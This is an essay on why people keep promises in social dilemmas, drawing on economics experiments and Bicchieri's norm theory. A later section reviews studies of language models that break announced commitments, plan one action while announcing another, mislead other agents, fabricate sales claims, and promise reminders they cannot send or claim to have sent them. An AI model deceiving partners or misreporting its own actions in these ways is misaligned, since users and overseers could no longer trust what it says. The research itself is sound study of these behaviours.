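Kerr, Garst and colleagues (1997), in *That Still, Small Voice*, conclude that a commitment made in group discussion is a personal norm, which people follow because of how they would feel about breaking it. In their first experiment, the effect of discussing a dilemma did not depend on whether group members chose anonymously, so fear of what others would think does not seem to explain it. A second experiment tested whether people were sticking to an earlier decision without thinking, but prompting them to be more mindful did not change the effect either.

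The cafeteria experiments support the same conclusion. Students received €4, and 63% of those who had promised to pay back at least half did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable consequences for them. In a group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% paid some back.

Whether others are watching still matters. Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, cites two 2023 studies as evidence that people dislike being seen to break a promise. People also want to think well of themselves, and anonymity doesn't remove that motive. But promises clearly keep much of their effect in private, and there are two main explanations for this.

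### Guilt at letting someone down

The first explanation is that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and people dislike giving others less than they think those others expect. Economists call this dislike guilt aversion. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied it in *Promises and Partnership*, using a game for two players, A and B. If A stays out, both get $5. If A goes in, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. The roll gives A $12 unless the die lands on one, so A gets $10 on average. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the $14 or rolled a one.

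Call B's estimate of A's confidence that B will roll τ (tau). B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars, and keeping the $14 lets A down by that amount. If γ (gamma) is the weight B puts on each dollar of disappointment, the two choices are worth:

- Keep: 14 − γ × 10τ
- Roll: 10

If B's γ is 0.6 and B thinks A is 50% confident that B will roll, keeping the money is worth 14 − 3 = 11, so B keeps it. If B then promises to roll and believes that A's confidence has risen to 80%, keeping the money is worth 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, and B does better to roll. The promise has changed B's choice without changing any payoff, and A has reason to believe it because A's belief is what makes B worse off for breaking it. But a B whose γ is below 0.4 will keep the money however confident A is.

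In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 44% of Bs chose to roll when nobody could send messages, and 67% did when B could write to A first. Only 39% rolled when A could write to B instead. They also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7. Across both versions, when B could write to A, 79% of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who did not promise.

Charness and Dufwenberg then asked each B to guess how likely the As thought a roll was. In every version, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than Bs who kept the money, as guilt aversion predicts. Reputation with the experimenters doesn't seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove the influence of an outside observer, gave statistically indistinguishable results.

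Vanberg (2008) pointed out in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* that a B who intends to roll for any reason may assume that A expected it, in which case those guesses would result from the decision instead of causing it. Bs who had promised guessed that the As' confidence was 63% on average, compared with 55% among Bs who had not promised. That 8-point difference is small to account for a 46-point gap in behaviour, although the question was about As in general and may have missed what B thought about the A who had read the promise.

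### Keeping one's word for its own sake

A simpler rival account is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects of them. Ellingsen and Johannesson model this as a fixed personal cost of being inconsistent. In the game with the die, a B whose cost is more than $4 will keep a promise to roll even if A never believed it.

Charness and Dufwenberg argued against this idea. They gave the example of poker players, who deceive each other without guilt because nobody at the table expects honesty. They also found that Bs with the same guess about A's confidence were no more likely to roll when B could send a message than when only A could. But that comparison is weak evidence if the guesses merely reflect what B has already decided.

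Both accounts are compatible with guilt, but they differ on whether it comes from disappointing someone or from breaking an obligation. Breaking a promise normally does both, because a promise binds the speaker and raises the listener's expectations. Vanberg found a way to separate the two.

He had 192 students in Jena play eight rounds, never with the same person twice. In each round, two players exchanged short messages before the computer picked one of them as the dictator. The dictator could keep €14 and leave the other player nothing, or take €10 and roll a die, which gave the other player a five-in-six chance of €12. Each player could expect an average of €10 if both would roll as dictator, but only €7 if both would keep. The dictator still gained €4 by keeping the €14, so the players faced something very like a social dilemma. Most promised each other that they would roll.

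After the messages, the computer gave half of the dictators a new recipient, who had been talking to somebody else. It told the dictators about the swap and let them read the new recipient's conversation, but it told the recipients nothing. The dictators therefore knew that a recipient who had received a promise was just as hopeful whether or not there had been a swap. If dictators keep promises to avoid disappointing people, they should roll as often for a new recipient who had been promised a roll as for a person they had promised one themselves, but if they care about keeping their own word, they should roll more often for the person they gave it to.

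These are the results for dictators who had promised to roll:

| Who had promised this recipient a roll? | Dictator's estimate of the recipient's confidence (0 to 1) | Share of dictators who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 0.80 | 73% |
| Somebody else | 0.76 | 54% |
| Nobody | 0.62 | 52% |

Dictators thought recipients with a promise from somebody else were about as hopeful as recipients with a promise from the dictator, but they rolled for them much less often. When the new recipient had no promise from anyone, dictators thought the recipient was noticeably less hopeful, but their behaviour hardly changed. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their promises for its own sake.

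The result also answers the objection that promises only reveal who was going to cooperate anyway. After a swap, dictators who had made no promise rolled 54% to 56% of the time, about as often as those who had. So people who made promises were more generous only to the person they had promised.

### Do expectations matter after all?

Ederer and Stremitzer objected that swapping partners changes more than Vanberg intended. The new recipient's expectations come from somebody else's promise, and people may feel responsible only for expectations they raised themselves. The two researchers therefore kept the partners together and changed the expectations.

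Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a version in which the dictator might be unable to give anything. The dictator wrote to the recipient, who could then leave with $2 or stay. If the recipient stayed, the computer chose either a reliable device, which gave the dictator a 5/6 chance of being able to share money, or an unreliable one, which gave a 1/6 chance. Both players knew which device was in use, but only the dictator knew whether sharing was possible. A recipient who fully trusted a promise of $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. For a dictator who could share, the promise and the cost of keeping it were therefore the same with either device, but the recipient's expectations were very different.

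Dictators who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. Among those who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that guilt aversion is conditional, so that we care about meeting other people's expectations mainly when our own promise supports them.

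Their figures also show that little of the giving depended on expectations. Dictators who had promised believed that recipients expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. This $5.90 drop in expectations reduced what they gave by only 60 cents. Guilt aversion can't explain giving more than they thought recipients expected, so most of the $6.48 they gave with the unreliable device must have had another cause. Some of it was probably ordinary generosity, since people who made no promise gave roughly $4.60.

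The conditional part of the theory has weaker support. The device had a larger effect after a promise than after no message, but not a reliably larger effect than after a message without a promise. People also chose whether to promise, and those who promised may already have been more sensitive to guilt. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly under half of the dictators were not sensitive to guilt at all.

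Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied promises and expectations in the same experiment. They ran Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome and told everyone whether the chance of a swap was 25% or 75%. Recipients who had received a promise had higher expectations when a swap was unlikely, and the dictators knew this. But dictators who stayed with their partners did not keep their promises more often when expectations were higher. They rolled 51% of the time when expectations were high and 58% when they were low. This result did not support the guilt-aversion explanation, which Dufwenberg had helped to propose.

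The support for commitment was only partial. When swaps were likely, promisers rolled 58% of the time for the person they had promised and 28% of the time for someone who had a promise from another player. When swaps were unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, too close to tell apart. Expectations did seem to affect some dictators who had been given a new recipient. When swaps were unlikely, those who had made a promise rolled 47% of the time if the new recipient had also received one and 24% if not. This is the reverse of what conditional guilt aversion predicts, since another player had raised the new recipient's expectations. Those two figures come from only 47 and 21 decisions.

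A later experiment in Rome, *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021), reversed Vanberg's result. It used the game in which A can stay out and only B can send a message, and added the swap. Bs who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the A they had promised, 70% for a new A who had received a promise from another B, and 59% for a new A who had received none. In this game, Bs responded to A's expectations regardless of who had made the promise.

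Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two games involve different kinds of promise. In Jena, both players could write and either might be the one to choose whether to roll, so they could make a deal in which each promised to roll if the other would. In the later Rome experiment, one player made a promise to another who could not reply. People may feel bound by a deal with a particular partner, but feel something closer to guilt aversion when they have only raised someone's hopes.

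Two other differences could also matter. First, an A who has gone in has already given up a sure payoff, perhaps because of a promise, whereas Vanberg's recipients gave up nothing. Grubiak mentions that promise breakers may be troubled by harm to someone who relied on the promise, as well as by guilt. Second, whether people promised distinguished them much more clearly in Rome, where fewer than half of the Bs made a promise. Bs who had not promised rolled only 29% to 39% of the time, whichever A they faced. In Jena, 79% of players promised, so knowing that someone had promised revealed little about them.

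Most social dilemmas are closer to Jena than to the one-sided game, because everyone can talk beforehand and everyone has a choice to make. So promises probably work there mainly because of commitment, and expectations play a smaller and less consistent role. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, also find that people feel bound to keep promises regardless of what the other person expects, though they identify two further motives.

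### What a promiser needs

Someone who keeps a promise for its own sake has to remember making it, and to whom. They must also feel worse about breaking it than about giving up whatever they would gain by breaking it. They don't need any view of what the other person expects. Remembering is easy in a laboratory, where the choice comes minutes after the conversation. The German students with the postcards had up to a week to act on their promise, and nearly half did not.

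In its original form, guilt aversion requires the promiser to estimate what the other person expects and to dislike falling short of it. Remembering the promise matters only because it helps the promiser estimate that expectation. A dictator who had forgotten the whole conversation could reread it, or read a stranger's, and be just as reluctant to disappoint. Conditional guilt aversion requires the memory, the estimate, and a dislike of letting down the person who received the promise.

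Experimenters can change what a partner expects, as Ederer and Stremitzer did, but they can't make a person forget a promise made five minutes earlier. They can do the equivalent with a language model by removing the promise from its input. Reluctance to break a promise is harder to observe in both people and models, because experimenters have to infer it from choices. A dictator in Jena who chose to roll gave up €4, but about half of the dictators did so even for people to whom they had promised nothing. The gap between 73% and 54% suggests that the dictator's own promise changed the choice of roughly one promiser in five.

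## Whether language models keep the promises they make

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give any weight to an announcement. They put one into the text a model reads and checked whether the model's choice followed it. The tests covered nine models, most of them from 2025, and six one-shot games.

The models played six games, one of which was a public goods game. In another, fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch too much. In a third, diners split a restaurant bill equally, and in a fourth, people choose whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. The fifth game needs one volunteer to give up a small gain to spare everyone a large loss, and in the sixth, a team earns a reward set by its laziest member. Each model read the rules, its own announcement and those of two to four other players,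 and then chose in private. The models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68%.

### Who gains when a model breaks its word

Shi and colleagues sort these deviations into four kinds by comparing the result with what would have happened if the model had done as it announced. They assume that the other players act as announced.

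| Kind of deviation | Model's own payoff | Result for the group | How often models did it when they could | Share of all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% | 29% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% | 16% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% | 3% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% | 9% |

The last column, which adds up their results for each model and game, shows that about half of all deviations were win-win, a milder picture than the headline figure gives. Suppose three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish. A model has announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps to this, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model breaks its word and catches only one, the lake survives and everyone, including the model, is better off.

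The public goods game puts each player's interest in conflict with the group's. Each player starts with 5 tokens, and the experimenters multiply whatever the group gives by 1.5 and split the result equally among the players. With five players, each token given returns 1.5/5 = 0.3 tokens to its giver, who therefore loses 0.7. If all five announce that they will give everything and then do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one of them gives nothing instead, that player ends up with 11 and the others with 6 each.

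Every deviation in this game meant giving less than announced. In groups of five, Qwen3-30B never did this, DeepSeek-v3.2 did it in 21% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B did it in 83%. A model that always gives nothing would have the same rate, because one in six possible announcements is to give nothing, and that is the only one such a model would keep.

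### What the 56.6% measures

The same reasoning gives a benchmark for the overall rate of broken announcements. Judging by the number of scenarios, each possible announcement came up equally often. A model that ignored its announcement would therefore match it half the time in the three games with two actions, and one time in six in the three games with six actions. It would break its announcement 67% of the time on average across the games. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%. The average model's rate was only ten points lower, so the announcements influenced what models did only a little.

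This result may not tell us much about promises. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, rather than letting the models make them, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. The same reasoning doesn't hold for people, since promises that experimenters write in advance have had only small effects on what people do. Many of the announcements were also not promises in the ordinary sense, because a player who announces a catch of five fish and takes only three has not let anyone down.

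The prompt also gave each model the goal of maximizing its final payout, so keeping a promise that lowered its payout would have meant disobeying the prompt. The experiment didn't include a version with a neutral prompt, which would have shown how much of the selfish deviation came from that instruction.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' written reasoning in 20,428 cases where they deviated from their announcements. They conclude that models usually break promises without stating any awareness of doing so. Their counts support a slightly weaker claim, since the models never mentioned the announcement in about 50% of the explanations and mentioned it without acknowledging the change in another 4%. The share with no mention ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini, which also seemed to ignore its announcements when making choices.

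This omission is hard to interpret because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model's choice can depend on things its explanation leaves out. The explanations also don't always match the choices. In one example, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch no fish. It then wrote that catching any would violate its promise, so zero was the best choice, but Shi and colleagues list its actual catch as five.

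### Announcements that models write themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the biggest weakness of the first experiment by letting GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick make their own announcements in the same six games. Five agents played together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action after seeing any earlier announcements, and made its final choice after all the announcements. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

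Shi and colleagues use the term commitment breaking for taking an action other than the one publicly announced. These are the rates in groups where all five agents used the same model:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering | 29% | 62% | 66% |
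| Going to the bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

How often a model kept its word depended on the game. Llama nearly always did what it had announced when fishing, but almost never when deciding whether to go to the bar. Claude's perfect record was in the weakest-link game, where everyone making the greatest effort is an equilibrium. Its agents all announced that effort and made it, earning the maximum of 5 points each. None of them could have earned more by breaking its word, so the result fits the account of talk as a way to settle on a joint strategy, without assuming any attachment to promises.

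In about 79% of the broken commitments in these groups, the agent's private plan had already named a different action from the one it announced. The share was above 99% for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the bill-splitting game, but under 5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game. There, GPT-5.2 agents mostly announced what they had planned, then chose a different action after reading the other announcements. They did this more often as the game went on.

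Shi and colleagues call the planned cases premeditated, but warn that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's choice. The prompts make "premeditated" harder to justify. The planning prompt had separate questions about what action the agent would take and what it would say in public, which encourages two different answers. The software also showed the agent its private plan again before the announcement and before the final choice. An agent that simply continued from its earlier text therefore had both a plan and an announcement to be consistent with. When the two conflicted, the agent usually followed the plan.

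### When honesty grows

Some groups became much more honest over the ten rounds, but this didn't always make them more cooperative. In the bill-splitting game, an expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. With five diners, ordering the expensive dish adds only $1.20 to a diner's own share of the bill, so it is always the better choice for that diner. But each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

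Claude's agents broke every commitment in the first round of this game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Their payoff stayed at about $2 throughout. They broke fewer commitments because they began to announce that they would order the expensive dish, which they had been ordering all along.

In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude went from 100% to 8%. We can work out how much the agents gave from their payoffs, because each token the average agent gives raises the average payoff by half a token above the starting 5. GPT-5.2's agents earned an average of 5.03 tokens in the last round, so they had learned to give almost nothing and to say so. Claude's earned an average of 6.07, so they gave about 2.1 tokens each.

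The Claude groups in the public goods game provide the best evidence from either experiment that models both keep their word and give up points to cooperate. This evidence is ambiguous because the same five agents played together repeatedly, which can make contributing worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about points.

In the bill-splitting game, the "deception" by Llama's groups consisted of announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, round after round. They earned an average of $2.99, almost the full reward for cooperation, but still gave each other trust scores close to the minimum. GPT-5.2's agents broke their commitments about as often but earned $2, because all of them ordered the expensive dish.

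Llama's false announcements had no clear purpose, since they could only discourage the others from cooperating. Perhaps the prompts, with their private plans and strategic decisions, led the model to treat saying one thing and doing another as part of the game. Whatever the reason, we can't tell from a high rate of broken commitments whether a group is cooperating.

### Mixing models that read announcements differently

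Llama did badly when it played with other models. In the bill-splitting game, one Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 per round, compared with $2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. They were wider when Llama announced last, even though it could then see every other announcement before making its own. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, every agent earned about $2, because both models kept ordering the expensive dish.

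Shi and colleagues explain the gaps by arguing that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. If so, a Llama agent that receives four promises to order cheap meals will order one itself and end up paying for the expensive meals the others order instead.

This fits the GPT-5.2 groups better than the Claude groups. GPT-5.2 misled Llama about its orders most of the time, but the Claude agents' deception rate was 14%, so they mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered it. Judging by the payoffs, Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half of those rounds. Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. If Llama had been following the announcements more closely than Claude did, its figure should have been the higher one.

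The explanation also doesn't predict the reversal that occurred when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents. Llama earned $2.85 more per round than GPT-5.2. When two Llama agents joined three Claude agents, Llama still earned $2.70 less than Claude. In the other games the gaps went in both directions, and in the public goods game none was larger than 0.45 tokens. Mixing models can therefore create lasting differences in earnings, but nobody has yet shown that these arise because the models understand promises differently.

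### Promises in free conversation

Both experiments limited each commitment to a single action from a short list. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in their own words and then move at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked promises in eight games per model. Two copies of GPT-4o picked the promises out of the negotiations and helped check them against later moves. The promises that models broke most often were promises to support another player or to join an attack.

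The models also differed in what they promised. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about attacking, whereas Mistral-Small mostly promised support or neutrality. A model's overall rate of betrayal therefore depends partly on which promises it makes, and assigning its announcements removes that factor. Diplomacy may also produce more betrayal than most settings, because people who play it expect some.

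Outside games, a model may promise something it can't do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay the rent the next morning. Most chatbots run only when the user writes to them, so one without a scheduling tool can't send a reminder later. Four small open models, which had no tools and weren't told about this limit, failed in 45.9% of their replies, usually by promising things they couldn't do and sometimes by claiming they had already done them. The automatic checker wrongly flagged some replies, but the rate was still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, with the same model acting as the judge.

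These failures are different from breaking a promise to earn more points. The model can't do what it promises, so it lets the user down as soon as it makes the promise, even if it would keep the promise if it could. This matters for cooperation because a partner may still rely on the promise.

### What makes models keep their promises

Telling the small models when they could run cut their failure rate to 25.0%, because they more often admitted that they couldn't help. This information made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. A firmer instruction, never to promise a later action without scheduling it, cut the failure rate by 41 percentage points for models without tools. But when a scheduler was available, the instruction also led models to refuse more reminders they could have set. Having the model rewrite any reply the checker flagged worked slightly better and caused fewer needless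 refusals. None of these fixes got models to use the scheduler reliably, which Tang and colleagues think would require changing the model itself.

Instructions can also tell a model who it owes a promise to. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put six models into a scripted workplace chat. For example, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and someone then tells it not to bother. If that person is Alice, or someone she has named to decide, the assistant no longer has to keep the promise. If it is another colleague, the assistant should check with Alice, even if the colleague outranks her.

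Models made opposite errors about when to drop a promise. The small Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was owed to had cancelled it directly. GPT-6.1 Sol never did that, but it dropped the promise in 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. Adding a paragraph stating who may cancel a request nearly eliminated GPT-6.1 Sol's error but didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, which typically acknowledged the cancellation and then carried out the task a few messages later.

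Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record what they had promised, to whom, and whether the promise still stood. Gemma-4-12B carried out 53% of cancelled promises without the ledger and 4% with it. But with the ledger, the model also began to record cancellations as valid no matter who made them, so it dropped many promises it still owed. The ledger worked best when combined with the rule. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, handled 49% of cases correctly with the rule alone and 83% with both.

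Reputation also appears to help, though perhaps only while it is at risk. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied merchant agents in a simulated marketplace. In one version, lying lowered a merchant's reputation, and a short note then reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales. In another, reputation stayed high whatever the merchant said, so the note never appeared. Fabrication fell in the version with the penalty but resumed once the merchants' reputations had recovered, so they don't seem to have acquired any lasting reason to be honest. The study tested false claims rather than promises, and it can't separate the effect of losing reputation from the effect of the note.

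### Consistency or obligation

A model can appear to keep a promise when it is only staying consistent with its earlier text. Unlike consistency, an obligation is owed to a particular person, ends when that person releases the speaker, and normally allows the speaker to do better than promised.

Qwen3-30B had the best record of keeping promises in the first experiment, but it seems to have acted more from consistency than from a sense of obligation. In the weakest-link game, it passed up nearly every chance to do better without harming anyone, including chances to help the whole team by making more effort than it had announced. A person who felt bound by a promise to make a small effort probably wouldn't think the promise ruled out a larger one. The model may also have been bad at working out its best choice, since its five answers to the same question often differed.

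The office experiment provides more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues added a note to each turn that named the open promise and the person it was owed to. With the note, Gemma carried out 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%, because the note still listed them as open. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the share fell to 32%. Gemma's behavior depended heavily on what the latest text listed as outstanding. Larger models kept better track, but most of them needed an explicit rule that a colleague can't cancel a promise made to Alice.

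So models can meet some of the requirements of human promise-keeping with help from the software around them. They can remember a promise if the software keeps a record of it in their input, and the strongest models can mostly tell whether they can keep it. Given a rule, they can also keep track of whom they owe it to. A model can write down what the other person expects, as guilt aversion requires, but neither of Shi and colleagues' experiments varied those expectations while holding the promise fixed.

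The requirement with the least support is that a speaker count breaking a promise as a drawback, to be weighed against any gain. When models had something to gain, their prompts told them to maximize it, and most of them gave their announcements little weight. When they had nothing to gain, as in the office chat, keeping the promise didn't show how much it mattered to them. A better test would offer a model a reward for breaking a promise, without telling it to maximize anything. It would also compare how the model acts on its own promise with how it acts on the same promise made by another agent, as Vanberg did with people. In some trials, the person who received the promise would release the model from it. If a model gave up the reward only for its own promise, and only when it had not been released, it would be doing more than staying consistent with the text.

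## Norms that a conversation brings to mind

People often treat each other fairly without having promised to. Someone who cuts a cake for friends, for example, usually cuts equal slices. Talking before a social dilemma may raise cooperation by reminding people that a social norm, such as fairness, applies. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed this explanation. *Covenants without Swords* (Bicchieri, 2002) argues that talk increases cooperation by eliciting social norms rather than by creating a group identity, and *The Grammar of Society* (Bicchieri, 2006) contains the full theory.

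### When people follow a norm

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know about and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others might reward or punish them.

The preference disappears if either expectation does. Someone who holds a personal principle, by contrast, will act on it more or less whatever others do. Following a convention such as driving on the right is in each driver's own interest once the others do, whereas social norms mostly concern situations in which following the rule means giving something up.

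A norm can exist even when people rarely act on it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a people in Uganda who recognised duties to share food and return gifts but took care to avoid situations where those duties would apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular, so a conversation could also remind people of a norm that makes them less cooperative.

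### How much a person has to care

Bicchieri turns the definition into a utility function, a formula for how much a player values each outcome:

U = π − k × L

Here π is the player's own payoff, and L is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the violator. The weight k ≥ 0 measures how much the player cares about the norm.

Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, and suppose the norm is to cooperate with a partner who cooperates. If you defect on a cooperative partner, they get 0 points instead of 30, so L is 30. L is also 30 if your partner defects on you, because Bicchieri assumes that people who care about a norm dislike being the victim of a breach as well as committing one. If you both defect, neither of you has broken the norm, since neither had a cooperative partner. The outcomes are now worth this much to you:

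| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 | −30k |
| **You defect** | 37 − 30k | 17 |

If you are certain that your partner will cooperate, cooperating is better when 30 is more than 37 − 30k, that is, when k is above 7/30 (about 0.23). You would have to mind your partner losing a point about a quarter as much as losing one yourself. When both players care at least this much, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game.

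You also need some confidence in your partner. If *p* is the chance that they will cooperate, cooperating is better when *p* is above (17 + 30k)/(10 + 60k). That means *p* must be above 80% when k is 0.5 and above 67% when k is 1. However much you care about the norm, *p* must be above 50%. A promise can work with less trust. If breaking your word would bother you more than losing 17 points, keeping it is better even if you are certain your partner will defect.

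### How talk could activate a norm

Bicchieri argues that people in an unfamiliar situation look for cues about what kind of situation it is, then apply the rule they associate with that kind, often without noticing. For example, handing over money can look like a purchase, a gift or a bribe, and people expect different conduct in each case. A laboratory game is unfamiliar to almost everyone who plays it, so a few minutes of discussion may determine what kind of situation the players think they are in.

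*I Cannot Cheat on You after We Talk* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2015) makes this step explicit in a version of the formula. There, k counts only if a player knows of a rule that fits the game and believes that the other players know of one and will follow it. A player who hasn't thought of any rule acts as if k were zero, however much they would care about the rule once reminded. Talk can therefore change what people do by bringing a rule to mind, even if it doesn't make them any kinder.

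A norm, unlike a promise, exists before the conversation and applies even to people who said nothing. The topic of a conversation can bring a norm to mind, and so can a task the players have just done together or the way someone describes the game.

The two explanations overlap, because Bicchieri thinks discussion works largely through promises and treats promise-keeping as a social norm. In her view, whether people keep their word depends on whether they expect others to, whereas Vanberg concluded that people value keeping it for its own sake. Bicchieri cites a 1988 experiment by John Orbell and colleagues, in which 84% of people cooperated in groups where everyone had promised to, compared with 58% in the other groups. In those other groups, the number of promises made no clear difference. These results fit a norm that people follow only when they expect enough others to follow it, but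 the groups in which everyone promised may have contained more cooperative people to begin with.

### Whether the topic matters

If talk works by reminding people of a relevant rule, what they talk about should matter a great deal. Bicchieri tested this with Lev-On and Chavez in 2010, using a trust game. An investor had $6 and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some pairs could talk about anything except who they were, while others could discuss only unrelated questions that the experimenters gave them. These are the average amounts:

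| Conversation before the game | Investor sent | Investor expected back | Trustee returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.63 | $3.54 | $1.92 |
| Unrelated topic, by computer | $3.28 | $4.28 | $1.94 |
| Unrelated topic, face to face | $4.17 | $5.56 | $3.33 |
| Free choice of topic, by computer | $5.14 | $7.43 | $5.14 |
| Free choice of topic, face to face | $5.57 | $8.36 | $7.57 |

Trustees had more to return when investors sent more, so the share they returned measures their behavior better than the amount. They returned about 24% of what they received when nobody talked, and 20% to 27% after talking about something unrelated. After a free conversation, they returned 33% if they had typed and 45% if they had talked face to face. Everyone played the game without talking first and the face-to-face game last, so practice may explain part of the difference between typing and meeting, but not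 the effect of the topic.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso see the effect of the conversation's topic as evidence for norms and against group identity. But people who could talk about the game could also make promises about it, so the experiment doesn't separate a norm of fairness from a promise to return the money. It also measured only what investors expected trustees to do, not whether trustees thought they ought to return anything, which is the other half of Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

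Bicchieri describes an experiment by Bouas and Komorita in which students played a social dilemma game in groups of four. They cooperated 13% of the time without discussion, 17% after discussing a rise in tuition fees, and 81% after discussing the dilemma itself. Those who had discussed tuition largely agreed with one another, but on average they expected only 1.25 of the other three members to cooperate, compared with 1.05 in groups that had not talked and 2.47 in groups that had discussed the dilemma. So agreeing on a subject they cared about did not lead students to expect cooperation in the game.

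*How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* tested whether communication increases cooperation by bringing norms to mind. In the first experiment, talking about the task raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, but unrelated talk did not. In the second, people cooperated more if they had sent a message about the task, and also if they had received a cooperative one. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate factor. Sending a message seemed to increase cooperation by making people think about fairness, and receiving one by making them think about trust.

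This is more direct evidence for the explanation than a cooperation rate, because the researchers measured the norms. But they did not control who had a norm in mind. Someone who has just written "let's both cooperate" may think about fairness because they have already decided to keep their word.

### An unrelated task that did help

The best evidence that norms can work without promises comes from *Encouraging cooperation* (2008). People discussed a coordination task that was unrelated to the coming dilemma but had consequences for them. They then cooperated more in the dilemma, both with members of their own group and with members of another. The discussion gave them no occasion to promise anything about the dilemma, and loyalty to their own group would not explain why they also cooperated more with outsiders.

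This result seems to conflict with the experiments in which unrelated talk had no effect. Both can be right if a conversation needs to give people an example of cooperation rather than information about the game. Students who complain together about tuition fees don't have to rely on one another. When people have to coordinate with something at stake, working together is the obvious thing to do, and they may carry that rule into the next situation. A coordination task probably also gives people evidence that others are reliable, so it may have raised their expectations directly. A good test between these explanations would give people the same experience of success without having them work together for it.

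How long an activated norm lasts is less clear. Bicchieri describes a public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker with two periods of ten rounds. Groups that never talked fell from about 50% cooperation to 10% in the first period, and from 40% to zero in the second. Groups that talked only in the first period stayed close to 100% throughout that period and were still at 85% at the end of the second. Bicchieri's explanation is that once people start following a norm, they carry on until something makes them reconsider.

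But in a 1996 experiment by Sara Kiesler and colleagues, people played six rounds with a human partner or a computer, and cooperation dropped sharply in the two rounds without discussion. Bicchieri counts this as support too, arguing that people were keeping promises made for particular rounds. That is plausible, but a theory that fits both persistence and sudden decline needs to predict which will occur.

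### Language models that share a lake

The best-known early test of talk among language models, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), used a different kind of dilemma, in which five agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 tons. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken and then talked. If fewer than five tons of fish were left, the fishery collapsed. Otherwise the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, each agent could take ten tons a month and the lake would still refill. Two other versions, about grazing and river pollution, used the same arithmetic.

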